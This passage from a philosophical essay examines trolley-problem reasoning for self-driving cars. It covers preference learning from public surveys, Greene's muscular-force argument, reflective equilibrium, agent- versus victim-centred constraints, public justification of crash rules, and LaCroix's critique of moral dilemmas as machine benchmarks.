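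Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion that combining many people's moral views may cancel out their individual mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result in 1785. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the same calculation shows that the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Collecting millions of answers therefore reduces the effect of random mistakes but also makes a shared prejudice look more certain.

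### Judgements that people would withdraw

Some human answers are slips that go against what the person really thinks. In the experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, people switched sides on 14% of their verdicts within about a week. If their views were settled and every switch came from a random slip, roughly 8% of the answers in either week would be slips. Slips shrink the differences between the scores that preference learning produces, but with enough raters the ranking stays the same.

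More data cannot correct a judgement that people make consistently and then reject. Moral Machine players, for example, favoured executives in the dilemmas but contradicted that preference on the sliders. A system trained on their choices would learn the preference but not that they had rejected it. Copying the preference would be hard to defend, since the players themselves would not endorse it. They also made each choice separately, whereas a car would apply the pattern to every crash.

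Age is less clear, because people who spare a child in a forced choice can, without contradicting themselves, want cars to have no rule about age. It would be a mistake to treat their choice between two drawings as support for a policy.

A simple remedy is to show raters the patterns in their own answers and let them remove any they reject before training begins. In 1951 John Rawls argued similarly that moral theory should start from considered judgements, which people make calmly and with confidence, and leave out those they make when frightened or likely to gain. But reflection isn't always reliable, and it did not shrink the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. People may also disown a preference because it is embarrassing to admit, but still judge real crashes by it.

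Designers who remove suspect judgements themselves are choosing the car's values while claiming to have learned them from the public. Letting raters make the corrections and publishing what they removed is more honest. Some discriminatory judgements would still remain, because some people endorse discrimination after careful thought, including a few of the experts Milford and colleagues interviewed. A society that wants to exclude such views needs a limit that applies whatever the raters prefer, such as the one German law sets for personal features. Preference learning could then help set the weights the law leaves open, such as how much delay a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room.

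## What philosophers can learn from the comparison

Preference learning can't supply the limits on what a car may learn, so designers still depend on moral argument. Some philosophers think they can in turn learn about a moral theory by seeing what happens when somebody has to program it.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, identifies three disputes among philosophers over the comparison: whether it is morally objectionable, whether real crashes are enough like trolley cases, and whether the writing on trolleys deals with what matters on the road, such as who created the danger. The moral objection is older than the debate about AVs. The novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whether a lifeboat should rescue one person or five, because she thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Kamm has the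 opposite complaint, that many car cases don't raise the question she cares about, which is what a bystander may do when everyone in danger is equally innocent.

Nyholm thinks the comparison is bound to help, because even listing the ways it fails shows what matters in real crashes. He also sensibly recommends combining it with other methods. But if a failed comparison also counts as useful, calling it useful doesn't tell us much, and more specific claims would be easier to test.

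### Making a theory answer every case

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in the 2000s that building ethical machines would improve ethics itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program has to produce some output in every situation it can meet.
2. Anyone who programs a moral theory must therefore decide what it implies in situations that its authors never discussed.
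3. Some of these decisions expose gaps or contradictions in the theory.
4. Programming a theory is therefore a good way to test it.

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties but gave no formula for deciding which one takes priority when they conflict. In 2006 they and Chris Armen described a program that advises health workers when to challenge a patient who refuses treatment. The program derived a rule from a few cases with agreed answers, which was that the worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and if accepting it would either harm the patient or forgo a large benefit. The Andersons said that no ethicist had stated this rule before.

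Programming cars exposes gaps in moral principles in the same way. A designer who wants to minimise harm has to choose between counting deaths and counting years of life, which can give different answers about whether to hit an 80-year-old or a 20-year-old. One who prefers Foot's principle has to decide who is the source of the danger when a motorcyclist skids partly because the car braked in front of him.

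One objection is that this test favours theories that are easy to compute. Della Foresta (2020) argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics, and discusses moral conflict as a problem for a deontological alternative. That may be a reason to build consequentialist machines, but it is not evidence that consequentialism is true, because an arbitrary rule such as "always hit whoever is on the left" is even easier to program and resolves every conflict.

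Consequentialism counts every later effect of a decision, including the deaths of riders who stop wearing helmets when they learn that the cars aim for helmeted riders. No computer in a car could add up all these effects, so the version that runs in cars is a simplified substitute. Consequentialism looks easy to compute only because programmers leave out everything that happens after the crash.

The argument also assumes that a theory should have an answer. Nyholm quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who thinks that in many trolley cases what the agent should do is indeterminate, and that the real moral issue is how the situation arose. If Wood is right, a program for such a case reflects the programmer's choice, and leaving the case open is not a flaw in the theory.

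The Andersons' argument therefore works against theories that are meant to be complete, such as harm minimisation. It has less force against Ross, who never claimed to offer a formula. Programming a theory is an efficient way to find its gaps, but philosophers still have to work out which gaps are faults.

### Bias or further principle

When people depart from a simple rule, such as minimising deaths, they may be making a mistake or following another principle. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) presents the trolley problem as a paradox, made up of three beliefs that can't all be true. Most people believe that a bystander may turn the trolley and that nobody may push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Yet the two acts don't seem to differ in any morally relevant way, since each kills one person to save five.

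Königs calls a solution optimistic if it finds a morally relevant difference between the cases. Such a solution has to identify the feature people are responding to and show that it deserves moral weight, since verdicts that depended on the victims' hair colour wouldn't show that hair colour matters. The pessimistic solution is that people's verdicts don't follow any morally relevant difference. Königs finds this more plausible, and advises anyone working on the ethics of self-driving cars to distrust verdicts about particular crashes and rely on more general judgements.

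The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has the best-known argument for dismissing some of these verdicts. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2009, about 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand. About 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. Greene's argument can be set out like this:

1. People's reluctance to sacrifice the man depends heavily on whether the killer uses muscular force.
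2. Muscular force makes no moral difference.
3. The reluctance is therefore poor evidence that the sacrifice is wrong.
4. Without such evidence, the case for saving the greater number is stronger.

Greene supports the argument with brain scans, which he takes to show that a fast emotional response drives the verdict against pushing. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the scans add nothing to the argument, because it depends on the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral intuition. Berker is right about this, but the intuition is very plausible, so his reply does not refute much of the argument.

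The experimental results weaken the argument more. Disapproval fell from 69% to 37% when the switch replaced the push, so a little over half of it remained when nobody touched the victim. A second experiment in the same paper found that muscular force mattered only when the killer intended the victim's death or injury as a means. Greene's evidence therefore doesn't separate the effect of muscular force from that of using someone as a means, which is much more plausibly morally relevant. The argument also doesn't explain why it seems wrong for Foot's hospital to make the gas, since nobody there touches the patient.

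AVs allow a cleaner test of whether muscular force explains moral judgements, because they never push anyone by hand. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Paulo and Kirchmair invent a case that Hölzer describes in his review. The brakes of an empty AV fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small AV into its path, killing the passenger inside. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is wrong, although they allow a car to swerve towards a smaller group. If most people agree, muscular force can't explain the difference, because software carries out both manoeuvres.

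A conflict between two verdicts also doesn't show which one to give up. Greene gives up the verdict against pushing the man, and would presumably sacrifice the passenger in the small car. Thomson eventually gave up the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, and the paradox supports her response as much as Greene's. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out that following Thomson would mean no longer treating a swerve towards someone as an option.

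Königs's advice to rely on general judgements doesn't settle the matter either, because these can be wrong too. For example, "a car should ignore people's personal features" sounds safe, but problems with it appear when a machine applies it.

### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

Rawls called one method for handling such conflicts reflective equilibrium. People start with principles and judgements about cases, and look for clashes between them. When they find one, they change whichever they have less reason to keep, and they repeat the process until everything fits together. Anything can be revised, including a general principle or a strong feeling about one case.

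Suppose a slow-moving AV can't avoid hitting either an adult, who would have a 1% chance of dying, or a small child, who would have a 9% chance. (All the figures are invented.) The car has a rule to ignore personal features, including size. It therefore treats the two as equal and chooses at random, so the average chance of a death is 5%, although it could have been 1%. A human driver who believed in the rule would probably steer towards the adult and never notice that she had broken it. The car follows the rule as written, and the rule's supporters discover that they meant something narrower. This is how the revision might go:

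| Current rule | Case that causes trouble | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore personal features | Adult or child: the car chooses at random | Count a feature if it affects how badly the person would be hurt |
| Count anything that affects how badly someone would be hurt | Two motorcyclists: the car aims for the one with the helmet | Never count a precaution against the person who took it |
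| The same, but never count a precaution against the person who took it | A lorry with a strong cab or a cyclist: the car must ignore the cab | Allow an exception when the cyclist's risk is far greater |

A person can also revise the judgement instead of the rule. Someone who thinks it unfair to aim for the helmeted rider may notice that she doesn't object to hitting the lorry, although its driver also paid for the protection that makes him the target. She might then decide that her judgement about the rider came only from sympathy for a careful person, and return to the second rule in the table. Or she might conclude that fairness matters in both cases, but that the lorry driver has too little at stake for it to decide the outcome.

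In 1974 the philosopher Peter Singer objected that this method fits a theory to opinions that may be prejudices. People who start from different judgements can also reach different equilibria, each of them coherent. Defenders answer that the process should also take in outside evidence, such as the finding that people's verdicts change with the order in which they see the cases. Such evidence helps to remove some bad judgements, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same equilibrium.

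Philosophers can test moral rules against cases without a machine, and did so for decades. A machine helps because it applies a rule even when the result is bad, and because a simulator can run the rule through thousands of crashes and pick out the ones people object to.

### A duty with nobody to hold it

Many deontologists state the constraint on killing from the agent's point of view. *I* must not kill, even to stop somebody else from killing more people. An AV makes it possible to ask what happens to this duty when there is no "I":

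1. If the constraint comes from something about agents, it applies only where an agent of the right kind acts.
2. An AV is not an agent of that kind.
3. Yet it seems wrong for an AV to run over a trapped pedestrian in order to get two dying passengers to hospital.
4. The constraint must therefore come, at least partly, from something about victims.

This argument would separate two kinds of theory that Woollard distinguishes. Foot and Warren Quinn give victim-centred accounts, in which a person's right not to suffer interference is stronger than anyone's right to help. Samuel Scheffler gives an agent-centred account, in which people need the distinction between doing and allowing harm to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. Woollard's own account combines both approaches. She argues that a person's body and belongings would not really be theirs unless others were forbidden to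 intrude on them and the person could sometimes refuse to let others use them.

A car has no understanding of itself to protect, so Scheffler's explanation doesn't apply to it directly. The victim's side of Woollard's account applies much more easily, because the pedestrian's body belongs to her whatever is about to hit it.

Defenders of agent-centred theories can reply that the argument leaves out the designer. Someone who sets a spring gun to shoot intruders kills the burglar it hits, even if she is asleep when it fires. On this view, the company kills the pedestrian by means of the car, and the constraint applies to the company. They could also dispute the second premise. Justice Everywhere reports Christian List's view that a car can have beliefs and act on them in the way a company can, though neither has conscious experience.

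The designer of an autonomous vehicle is in a different position from a driver, and Woollard warns against assuming that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing harm oneself. But if an autonomous vehicle shoves someone's car into the path of a runaway lorry, that person has the same complaint as if a human driver had done it. This is some evidence for a victim-centred account.

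The comparison also separates a bystander's duty not to harm people from the bystander's partial freedom not to help them, which usually go together in human cases. An empty car seems to keep the duty but lose most of the freedom, since it has no life or body of its own. Few people would let five strangers die to spare a car minor damage, even though the car is its owner's property. This suggests that the duty depends more on the victim and the freedom more on the agent, which should interest theorists of doing and allowing harm.

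The argument remains tentative because its third premise relies on a judgement about an unfamiliar kind of machine. If people need a new convention to decide what counts as a car doing harm, as Woollard thinks they may, philosophers won't learn from it what the old distinction between doing and allowing harm was based on.

### Rules for people who disagree

A driver who swerves acts on her own moral views, but a rule for every car also binds people who reject the reasons behind it. Many political philosophers think such a rule needs public justification, meaning reasons that the people subject to it could accept despite their different moral and religious views. On this view, even if a utilitarian is right that cars should minimise harm, utilitarian reasons alone don't justify imposing that rule on everyone.

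Nyholm recounts an incident that shows the difference between a private choice and a public rule. At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would always put the people inside first. After an outcry, he said that reporters had taken his words out of context. Few people object when human drivers protect themselves, but a company that announces the same behaviour as a policy has to justify it to the people it would endanger.

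*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) gives a Kantian version of the argument. It proposes that machines should follow only what Kant called duties of right, or justice. An action is rightful if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Kant's duties of virtue also concern people's motives, which a car doesn't have.

The philosophers Schmidt and Brändle draw on Rawls instead. They argue that a politically acceptable rule can't rest on any single comprehensive moral doctrine but can still be ethical if it rests on beliefs that people with different doctrines share. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A ban on weighing social status seems to meet this standard. Kantians can support it because everyone has equal dignity, many religious believers because everyone is equal before God, and consequentialists because a car that spared executives would cause fear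 and resentment.

But the same method may not settle whether a car should swerve towards one person to save two. Members of Germany's Ethics Commission could not fully agree on such cases, and a car still has to do something. Public justification also depends on the moral claim that people are free and equal and deserve reasons they can accept. It therefore doesn't replace moral truth, and Keeling's reply to Himmelreich's political objection applies here too, because the public could agree on an immoral rule. The argument does show that a true moral theory is not enough to justify imposing a rule. Philosophers who think only about a lone driver can easily miss this.

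Paulo and Kirchmair try to combine public opinion with moral theory. They adapt collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method that Savulescu (2021) developed with Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. Researchers collect the public's judgements, remove those that seem to result from bias or bad survey design, and compare the rest with the leading moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. When the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to decide.

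Moral Machine players strongly favoured the young, but 61.1% of the people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to treat all ages equally. Paulo and Kirchmair think moral theory is also divided, since utilitarians would usually save the young and Kantians would forbid choosing by age. They conclude that the car should ignore age because human rights include a right not to suffer discrimination.

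Hölzer makes two good criticisms of Paulo and Kirchmair. They seem only to add up the support on each side, whereas in Rawls's method principles and judgements change each other, as happened when the rule about personal features was applied to the child. Their tie-breaker, human rights, may also not be independent of the moral theories that forbid discrimination, because both forbid it for much the same reasons.

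Hölzer also questions a figure that is very important to the book. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible when they could choose equal treatment, and that only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reads the supplementary data for the second study the other way round, with 81.6% choosing equality. Bigman and Gray's first study does support a preference for saving more lives, since equal treatment was not the most common answer to that question. But if Hölzer is right, the preference depends heavily on how researchers word the alternative.

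Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equal" treatment can mean different things. Anyone using the method has to find out which meaning people have in mind before treating their answers as support for one policy.

### Testing theories and scoring machines

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers make a category mistake when they use moral dilemmas as benchmarks for machines. His argument has four main steps:

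1. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against.
2. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, because philosophers design them to be hard.
3. Researchers fill the gap with survey data, such as the choices of Moral Machine players.
4. The score therefore measures how closely a machine agrees with people on average, and not how ethical it is.

LaCroix thinks dilemmas are meant to help explain why people's verdicts change from one case to the next. The conclusion has the form "if your intuitions are like this, here is what explains them". Lawlor similarly compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments, in which the interesting result comes from setting two cases side by side. A benchmark that scores each case separately and averages the results does not show how verdicts differ between cases.

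The confusion could have practical effects. If passing a set of trolley cases became the accepted standard, a manufacturer could advertise its car as ethical even though the test showed only that the car's choices were popular.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with people is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses the point, because researchers often present their scores as measuring ethics itself. His answer is fair as a complaint about labelling, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who openly claims to measure agreement, as Takemoto does with language models.

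The second step is harder to defend in full. If dilemmas had no right answers, they couldn't refute theories either. The surgeon's case counts against simple harm minimisation only if killing the patient really is wrong, and most people are far surer of that than of what a car should do when it must choose between five pedestrians and its own passenger. How much a case can show about a theory or a machine depends on how sure people can reasonably be of the answer.

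Engineers can run some useful tests without resolving any contested dilemma. They can check whether a car follows the rule its makers have published, or whether it treats two riders differently because of their skin colour. They can also test easy cases. A car that hits five people when the next lane is empty and safe has failed on any serious moral theory, including the "Kantian" policy that Mbrice and colleagues trained to keep its course. LaCroix's argument is compatible with all of these tests. It rules out only inferring that a car is ethical from a high score on disputed cases.
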